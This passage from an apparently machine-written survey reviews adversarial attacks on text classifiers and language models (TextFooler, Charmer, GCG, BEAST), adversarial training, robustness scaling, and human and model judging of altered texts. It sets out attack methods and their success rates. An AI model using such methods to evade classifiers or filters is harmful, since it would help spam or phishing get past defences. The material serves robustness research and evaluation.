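| With TextFooler's examples | 88.2% | 49.7% | 20.8% | 19.8% | 16.0% |
| With TextGrad's examples | 80.4% | 33.9% | 27.6% | 41.1% | 50.6% |

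Training on TextFooler's examples tripled the model's accuracy under TextFooler's attack, to almost 50%. But TextGrad reduced the same model's accuracy to 16.0%. The model's accuracy under all four attacks together is therefore at most 16.0%, since a text must withstand every attack to count as correct.

The same reasoning applies to the model trained with TextGrad. Its 50.6% accuracy under TextGrad overstates its robustness, because BERT-Attack lowered its accuracy to 27.6%. It was still more accurate than the other model under every attack except TextFooler, but it lost eight more points of accuracy on unaltered text.

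Training against one kind of edit may not help at all against another. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained BERT on single-character edits from Charmer, Charmer's success rate fell from 64.0% to 20.3%, but TextFooler still succeeded on 95.2% of sentences, the same as before. Training with TextGrad instead lowered TextFooler's success rate to 71.4%, while Charmer's rose from 64.0% to 67.3%. They conclude that training with TextGrad made the model more vulnerable to character edits, but the 3.3-point increase is smaller than the standard deviation of 4.9 points over five training runs.

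### When gradients lose to queries

Access to gradients does not guarantee a stronger attack. HotFlip was the weakest attack on RTE against all six robustly trained models, and on SST-2 it fooled ordinary BERT on only 56.1% of sentences, compared with 82.8% for TextFooler. Hou and colleagues attribute its weakness partly to how it chooses positions. The ASCC model would have looked very robust on SST-2 if it had been tested with GBDA alone, which succeeded on only 27.7% of sentences, compared with 83.5% for TextFooler.

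Gradients are especially hard to use for typos because BERT takes word pieces as input, not letters. It has no gradient for a single letter, and one typo can change how it splits the whole word. CWBA, a white-box attack from 2022, gets around this by searching over word pieces while limiting the number of character edits. In Abad Rocamora and colleagues' tests against BERT, it succeeded on 72.9% of SST-2 sentences and 86.7% of AG's News items. Charmer, which only queries the model, succeeded on 100% and 98.5%. It was also faster on the news items, taking 9 seconds per text compared with CWBA's 174.

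Charmer also beat TextGrad on all five datasets that Abad Rocamora and colleagues used, for example by 97.7% to 77.4% on QNLI, a task about whether a sentence answers a question. But TextGrad replaces whole tokens while Charmer edits characters, so this comparison is weaker evidence about gradients. In a fairer test, they tried a gradient-based version of Charmer, and it did worse than the query-based version.

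### Are larger models harder to break?

A weak attack can make a larger model look much more robust than a smaller one. BERT has about 110 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and Llama 2-Chat 7B has about 7 billion. The table compares the two models in experiments by Abad Rocamora and colleagues. Charmer-Fast is the faster version of the Charmer attack.

| Task | DeepWordBug, BERT | DeepWordBug, Llama 2 | Charmer-Fast, BERT | Charmer-Fast, Llama 2 |
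|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 81.4% | 50.8% | 100.0% | 95.5% |
| QNLI | 71.6% | 49.9% | 94.7% | 93.5% |
| RTE | 65.7% | 51.0% | 89.6% | 97.1% |

Llama 2 looks far more robust than BERT, a smaller model, under DeepWordBug but not under Charmer-Fast. DeepWordBug's success rate is 15 to 31 percentage points lower against Llama 2, while Charmer-Fast's differs only slightly on two tasks and is higher against Llama 2 on the third. BERT had also been trained for each task, whereas Llama 2 only received a prompt, but this is true for both attacks, so it doesn't explain why their results differ.

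*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) compared models of many sizes within the same family, which better isolates the effect of size. The researchers trained classifiers from ten Pythia models, with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and from Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. The tasks included detecting spam, classifying IMDB reviews and judging which of two chatbot conversations was more helpful or more harmless. There were also two artificial tasks. In one, the model had to decide whether two passwords matched, and in the other, which of two words was longer.

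The attacks did not rewrite the text but added a short string of tokens at the end. This can be a safer way to keep the correct label. In the password task, for instance, the instructions tell the model to ignore anything after the user's password. Howe and colleagues used three attacks:

- *RandomToken* adds ten random tokens and draws ten new ones until the model errs or the queries run out.
- *GCG* also adds ten tokens. In each round, it uses the gradient to list promising replacements, tests 128 changes of a single token, and keeps the best.
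- *BEAST* adds 25 tokens one at a time with a beam search that needs only the model's scores.

RandomToken could make 1,280 attempts per text. On spam, reviews and passwords, GCG ran for ten rounds, so it also tested about 1,280 versions of each text, but guided by a gradient. On the other three classification tasks, Howe and colleagues ran GCG for only two rounds. They varied the strength of the attacks to keep success rates away from 0% and 100%, where differences between models would disappear.

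Larger models were more robust only on some tasks. On IMDB reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On the word-length task, size made no difference. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on IMDB and on judging harmlessness, but not on spam.

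The apparent benefit of size also depended on the attack. Howe and colleagues measured how steeply each attack's success rate rose with additional computation, relative to the computation used to train the model. On the password task, RandomToken gained less from extra computation against larger Pythia models, but on the word-length task it gained more against larger models. Size hardly mattered for GCG on either task. On spam, GCG gained less against larger Pythia models and BEAST gained more. A researcher who used only one of these attacks could have reported that size helps, hurts or makes no difference, depending on the attack and task. In the OASIS experiments, the choice of label-only attack had a similar effect on the comparison between the two versions of Qwen2.5.

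### More computation for the attacker

Howe and colleagues found that success rates rose smoothly with the amount of computation the attacker used. They fitted the relationship with a straight line:

log₁₀( ρ / (1 − ρ) ) = a × log₁₀(κ) + b

Here ρ is the attack success rate, κ is the computation used for the attack, and a and b are constants for a given model, task and attack. The fraction ρ / (1 − ρ) is the odds of success, so doubling the computation multiplies the odds by 2^a.

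Suppose a is 1 and an attack succeeds on 2% of texts. With ten times the computation, it would succeed on about 17%, and with a hundred times, about 67%. A model that looks almost unbreakable at one query budget may therefore fail most of the time at a larger one. Measuring how quickly the success rate rises requires results at several budgets.

Adversarial training increases the computation an attack needs. On spam classification, GCG succeeded about half the time against Pythia models when it used a millionth of the computation used to train them. After adversarial training that used only 0.001% as much computation as the original training, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time. With more rounds of adversarial training, the success rate fell below 5% for models of all sizes. Larger models needed fewer training examples but more computation to reach a given level of robustness.

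The attacker still had the advantage at every model size. When the defender doubled the computation spent on adversarial training, the attacker needed less than double to keep the success rate at 2%. The advantage shrank as the models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defence could eventually take less computation than attack if the trend continues. This extrapolates from models of up to about 12 billion parameters and assumes that the attacker keeps using GCG.

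The attack used in training also mattered. Training on RandomToken's examples lowered GCG's success rate against small Pythia models from above 95% to below 75%, while larger models gained less. Howe and colleagues suspect that the small models learned something simple about unexpected text at the end of the input, which the larger models had already learned.

Models trained on GCG's examples withstood the weaker BEAST attack, but their robustness depended on where the attack placed its extra tokens. The training examples all had these tokens at the end of the text. When GCG inserted them 90% of the way through instead, the larger Pythia models kept most of their robustness and the smaller ones lost more of theirs. When GCG put them at the beginning, no model was reliably robust.

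## Do the altered texts keep their meaning?

Many altered texts do not keep their meaning, and some no longer fit their original label. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked 378 people to judge the sentiment of short reviews. Participants gave the correct label 88.8% of the time for unaltered reviews and 71.9% for reviews that an attack had altered.

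A weak search makes a classifier look too robust, while invalid results, meaning altered texts whose correct label has changed, make it look less robust than it is. The classifier's new answer to such a text is right but still counts as a successful attack. Invalid results also make the smallest change needed to fool the classifier look too small.

### Why a better search can make this worse

An attack selects the texts on which the classifier changes its answer, and a reasonably good classifier changes its answer most often when the meaning has changed. Suppose an automatic check passes 10,000 altered versions of positive reviews, of which 500 are now negative. The classifier changes its answer on 80% of those 500 and on 1% of the other 9,500. That gives 400 invalid results and 95 adversarial examples, so 81% of the apparent successes are invalid, even though 95% of the texts that passed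 the check were still positive. If the classifier erred on 0.1% of the reviews that were still positive, the invalid share would be 98%.

A stronger search tries more texts than a weak one, so it is more likely to find one that the check wrongly accepts, especially if the review has no real adversarial example. This need not happen when the checks are strict. Morris and colleagues ran TextFooler's greedy search and the genetic search under the same strict checks, and people rated the results almost equally for preserving meaning (4.06 and 4.11 out of 5). But the success rates were also close (10.6% and 12.0%), so this is only weak evidence that strict checks prevent the problem.

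### What the automatic checks measure

Most word-swap attacks use some of the following checks, which Roth and colleagues describe in their survey:

- *Part of speech.* The substitute must be the same part of speech as the original word. This removes some words that fit only another sense of the original.
- *Embedding distance.* The vectors of the two words must be close. Attacks often measure this by cosine similarity, cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|), which is 1 when the vectors u and v point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.
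- *Sentence-encoder similarity.* A neural network turns each text into a single vector, and the attack compares the two vectors in the same way.
- *Fluency.* A language model must find the new word, or the whole text, sufficiently probable.

TextFooler uses the first three. In one of Morris and colleagues' examples, it replaced "hardly" with "just" in a review that called a film "always watchable yet hardly memorable". BERT then classified the review as positive instead of negative, with a probability of 99.8%. Both words are adverbs, and they mean nearly the same thing in "she had hardly arrived", which may be why their vectors are close. In this review, however, the swap turns a complaint into faint praise, so "positive" is at least defensible.

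How an attack applies a similarity check can matter as much as the threshold. TextFooler compares each new version with the previous one, so small changes can add up without any version failing the check. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) kept TextFooler's thresholds but compared every version with the original text. The attack's success rate against BERT fell from 85% to 25% on AG's News and from 90% to 49% on Yelp reviews.

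Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, tested the checks that attacks use to preserve meaning. They took news items that TextFooler had attacked and put different kinds of words in the positions it had changed. Antonyms lowered the sentence encoder's similarity score by about as much as synonyms did. Even putting random common words in up to ten positions left the score at roughly 0.80 or higher, and many attacks set their minimum score at about 0.85 or lower.

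The embedding check did better on antonyms. Chiang and Lee scored how well it separated true synonyms from other words, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.98 for antonyms but only 0.63 for words that are synonyms of the original in some other sense. For different forms of the same word, such as "recommend" and "recommends", it scored 0.43, because these forms tend to be closer to the original than true synonyms. Raising the threshold therefore favours changes of word ending, which are often ungrammatical.

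LanguageTool, a widely used grammar checker, misses many of these errors. Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.4 wrong verb forms into each of 1,039 correct news items, and LanguageTool reported about one error per item. They also noticed that a stricter version of TextFooler often produced wrong verb forms, which passed both of its checks, a high embedding threshold and LanguageTool.

### How many substitutes are real synonyms?

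Chiang and Lee also classified the word substitutions in 4,140 news items that PWWS had altered to fool BERT. PWWS takes its substitutes from WordNet, which lists synonyms separately for each sense of a word, but PWWS ignores these distinctions. For "recommend" in "I highly recommend it", WordNet lists "commend" under the intended sense and "urge" under another. Of the 26,600 substitutes, only about 20% were synonyms in the right sense, while about 75% were synonyms of a different sense and about 4% were other forms of the same word.

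Other sources of substitutes did worse by this measure. A word's 30 nearest neighbours in a counter-fitted embedding included, on average, 0.22 synonyms in the right sense and 1.01 in a different sense. BERT's 30 best guesses for a blanked-out word included, on average, 0.08 in the right sense and 0.36 in a different sense.

These counts are not a direct measure of how many adversarial examples are invalid. A program guessed the sense of each word, and Chiang and Lee acknowledge that people did not review the large group of words outside WordNet's lists. A substitute can also be a poor synonym without changing the correct label. For example, a football report that says "urge" instead of "commend" is still a sports story.

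### Asking people whether the meaning survived

Jin and colleagues presented TextFooler in 2019 as an attack that preserves meaning, grammar and the labels people give. Morris and colleagues tested the claim about meaning a year later. For each combination of attack and dataset, they showed crowd workers 100 successful examples, with the original and altered texts side by side and the differences highlighted. Ten workers per example rated whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average was 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues, both below the 4 ("agree") that Morris and colleagues had set as the standard.

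Morris and colleagues then looked for similarity thresholds that matched people's judgement. Workers rated pairs of words and, separately, texts that had passed different sentence-similarity thresholds. On average, the workers agreed that the meaning was the same at a word similarity of about 0.9 and a sentence similarity of about 0.98. Morris and colleagues applied these thresholds to TextFooler, added LanguageTool, and ran the attack against BERT again.

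| Texts | Success, original rules | Success, stricter rules | Meaning rating, original rules | Meaning rating, stricter rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| MR sentences | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| SNLI pairs | 94.5% | 7.2% | not rated | not rated |
| MNLI pairs | 95.1% | 14.8% | not rated | not rated |

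The success rate fell by 71 to 88 percentage points. The word-similarity rule caused most of this drop, and without it the success rate rose again to between 53% and 87%. Removing the grammar checker raised the success rate by less than two points.

Some of the lost successes were probably real adversarial examples. The thresholds mark where people agree on average, and Hauser and colleagues object that the thresholds exclude many swaps that people accept at lower similarity scores.

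Hauser and colleagues had workers rate single swaps instead of whole texts. They took 100 swaps from each of four attacks on BERT and showed each swap in a short window of text. Five workers then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that the swap preserved the meaning. Only 24% of TextFooler's swaps scored above 5 ("somewhat agree"), compared with 13% for PWWS, 7% for BERT-Attack and 3% for BAE.

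An attack usually changes several words, and Hauser and colleagues called it valid only if every swap was. If p(i) is the probability that an attack changes i words, and q is the share of valid swaps, they estimate the share of valid attacks as

Σ_i p(i) × q^i

With q at 0.24, an attack has a 24% chance of being valid if it changes one word, 6% if it changes two, and 1.4% if it changes three. By this calculation, between 96% and 99% of the successful attacks were invalid. The formula assumes that swaps are independent, and Hauser and colleagues argue that this makes the estimated share of valid attacks too high.

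A more serious problem is that the 96% figure is about whether the meaning changed, while the definition of an adversarial example is about whether the correct label changed. Half of the test texts were news items to sort by topic. Replacing "Monday" with "Thursday" in a report on share prices changes its meaning, but the correct label is still business.

### Asking people for the label

Dyrmishi and colleagues asked people directly whether each review was positive or negative. They used nine word-swap attacks on DistilBERT, with film and service reviews of up to 50 words. Each participant saw five altered and five unaltered reviews in random order, without the originals of the altered ones. Participants also said whether a person had written each review or a computer had altered it, and rated how clear it was.

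The next table sets the results for four of the attacks beside Hauser and colleagues' ratings of single swaps.

| Attack | Swaps rated as preserving meaning (Hauser and colleagues) | Correct labels from readers (Dyrmishi and colleagues) | Reviews that readers thought a computer had altered (Dyrmishi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 24% | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| PWWS | 13% | 74.8% | 65.5% |
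| BERT-Attack | 7% | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| BAE | 3% | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Unaltered reviews | – | 88.8% | 21.4% |

The two studies rank the attacks in the same order but lead to very different conclusions about TextFooler. By Hauser and colleagues' standard, about 4% of its successful attacks are valid. In the other study, readers labelled the reviews it altered correctly almost as often as unaltered ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. TextFooler often damages the meaning without reversing the sentiment, so most of its successes on short reviews seem to be mistakes by the classifier.

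Readers judged the sentiment of BAE's altered reviews correctly only slightly more often than they would have by guessing. If every altered review were either as clear as an unaltered one or completely reversed, the figures would mean that about 43% of BAE's reviews had reversed, compared with about 4% of TextFooler's. Many of BAE's are probably just unclear. BAE had the strictest sentence-similarity threshold of the four attacks, 0.936, but did not check the similarity of individual words. Its replacement words come from BERT and fit the sentence even when they change its meaning, which may also explain why readers were less suspicious of BAE's reviews than of the others.

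Hauser and colleagues found a related pattern in the training data. For each word that an attack on AG's News removed or inserted, they looked up the topic in which the word was relatively most frequent. This was the correct topic for 53% of the words BAE removed and 9% of the words it inserted. With four topics, words chosen without regard to topic would match about 25% of the time. BAE's substitutes therefore tended to be more typical of other topics, and a classifier that counted words would have changed its prediction too.

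Dyrmishi and colleagues found that readers were less suspicious of texts with fewer changed words, but found no link between the share of words changed and whether readers gave the correct label. This matters for any attack that looks for the smallest change that fools the classifier, because changing one word can be enough to reverse a review. The study sampled texts evenly from bands of up to 40% of words changed, so heavily altered reviews may be over-represented.

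### How far judges can be trusted

When people judge whether an altered text keeps its meaning, their answers depend on how the question is worded. Morris and colleagues warn that people call two texts "similar" when the texts share most of their words, even if the meaning differs. In Hauser and colleagues' first trial, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserved the meaning, apparently because both words fit the sentence. Hauser and colleagues then added a note and an example to the instructions.

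Such differences help explain why researchers who test their own attacks often report better results. In *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020), crowd workers labelled 100 altered texts from each dataset, and on IMDB reviews their accuracy was only 2% lower than on the originals. Zhao Meng and Roger Wattenhofer, who wrote the paper, were among Hauser's co-authors a year later. Their result is compatible with Hauser's, because a long review can lose the meaning of several phrases and still be clearly favourable.

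*Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) used separate groups of people to write and rate attacks. The first group wrote attacks by swapping words, with a success rate of 48.8% on 170 reviews. The second rated the sentiment and naturalness of both the human and the automatic attacks. Each text had an average of only 3.55 raters, so one careless answer can change a text's rating.

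Even careful people disagree. In Morris and colleagues' study, an average of only about five of the ten workers chose the most common of the five possible answers. Researchers still rely on human labels to check altered texts, as Guo and colleagues did in 2026 for label-only attacks.

Language models can judge far more texts than people can, and researchers now often use them to judge attacks on chat models. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), which tests whether language models hold their position or give in under attack, compares a language-model judge with human annotators on 152 responses. It measures agreement with Cohen's kappa:

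κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which two judges agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. If both say "held" half the time and they agree on 70% of the items, κ is 0.4. κ was between 0.405 and 0.469 between the model and people, and 0.395 between two people on a subset of 30 items. The model was about as reliable as a second person, but neither was very reliable on this task. Most disagreements were over borderline cases.

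*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. It uses 6,442 human-verified samples to test language models that judge whether chat models' answers are safe, and finds that on average they do only slightly better than chance. Such judges usually agree closely with people on ordinary test sets, but they are less accurate on the unusual texts that attacks produce. They also overestimate how often attacks succeed.

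Neither study covers altered inputs to a classifier, where the judge's task is easier, such as deciding whether a review is still favourable. But the second result suggests a risk in using a language-model judge as a constraint in an attack, as Bethany and colleagues did with GPT-4o. The search would then favour texts that the judge wrongly accepts, as it does with a sentence encoder.

### Do the changes have to go unnoticed?

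Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that an attack should also produce text that looks natural. Their reason is that fake news, hate speech and phishing messages have to work on a human reader after they get past the filter, and text that looks machine-altered will fail with that reader. In their study, readers suspected that a machine had changed 60.3% of the altered reviews. When told how many words had changed, they correctly identified 52.4% of the changed words.

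That is true of a phishing email that pretends to come from a bank. It is less true of spam, which only has to get through and tell the reader what is for sale. Morris and colleagues give the example of someone who distributes pirated documents to readers who know the file has been altered to evade detection and do not mind as long as they can read it. Dyrmishi and colleagues accept that the right criteria depend on the use, and ask researchers to state which system and which attacker they have in mind.

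Altered texts can look suspicious and still show a tester how much change a classifier withstands. If a review reads oddly but is still plainly favourable, its correct label has not changed, so a classifier that calls it unfavourable has made a mistake.

Researchers disagree about character-level attacks, which introduce typos. Dyrmishi and colleagues left them out of their study because readers notice them easily and spelling checkers can often reverse them. Abad Rocamora and colleagues recommend them because they usually leave the meaning intact. A reader who sees "terible" knows which word the writer meant, and the correct label stays the same. For comparison, Abad Rocamora and colleagues cite a result that Hou and colleagues reported for their own method, TextGrad, in which 56.5% of attacks changed the meaning. Changing one character can still reverse the meaning, as when "not funny"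 becomes "now funny". An attack that tries every single-character edit will find such a change if it fools the classifier.

The numerical evidence that character edits preserve meaning is weaker than the argument that they do. On AG's News, Charmer's altered texts had an average similarity of 0.95 to the originals, compared with 0.84 for TextFooler's. But those scores come from a sentence encoder, and in Chiang and Lee's tests this kind of check barely distinguished synonyms from antonyms.

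### When strict rules leave little to search

Stricter constraints remove invalid texts, but they can also remove nearly all other adversarial texts. Hauser and colleagues applied TextFooler's minimum word similarity of 0.5 to the other three attacks. BAE's success rate fell from 14.3% to 0.3% on AG's News and from 31.5% to 0.4% on Yelp, because BERT suggested very few words that were close enough to the original in the embedding and also kept the sentence similarity above 0.936. This shortage of candidates also makes different search algorithms give similar results under strict constraints.

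Hauser and colleagues conclude that BERT is much more robust than research on attacks suggests. With a word similarity of at least 0.8 and a sentence similarity of at least 0.90, TextFooler succeeded on 7.5% of AG's News items and 11.1% of Yelp reviews. Part of that robustness may be real, but an attack will fail against any classifier if the rules permit almost no altered texts. Morris and colleagues more carefully describe the models as relatively robust to current synonym-substitution attacks, and leave open how BERT would cope with paraphrases that preserve the meaning. Reporting how many altered texts the rules allowed would make a low success rate easier to interpret.

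A tester can also keep the rules fairly loose and have people label a sample of the successful texts. If the attack succeeds on 90% of texts and 70% of its results keep the correct label, it has found real adversarial examples for about 63% of the texts. The classifier may be weaker than that figure suggests, because most attacks stop at the first text that changes the classifier's answer. When that text is invalid, a longer search might have found a valid one.
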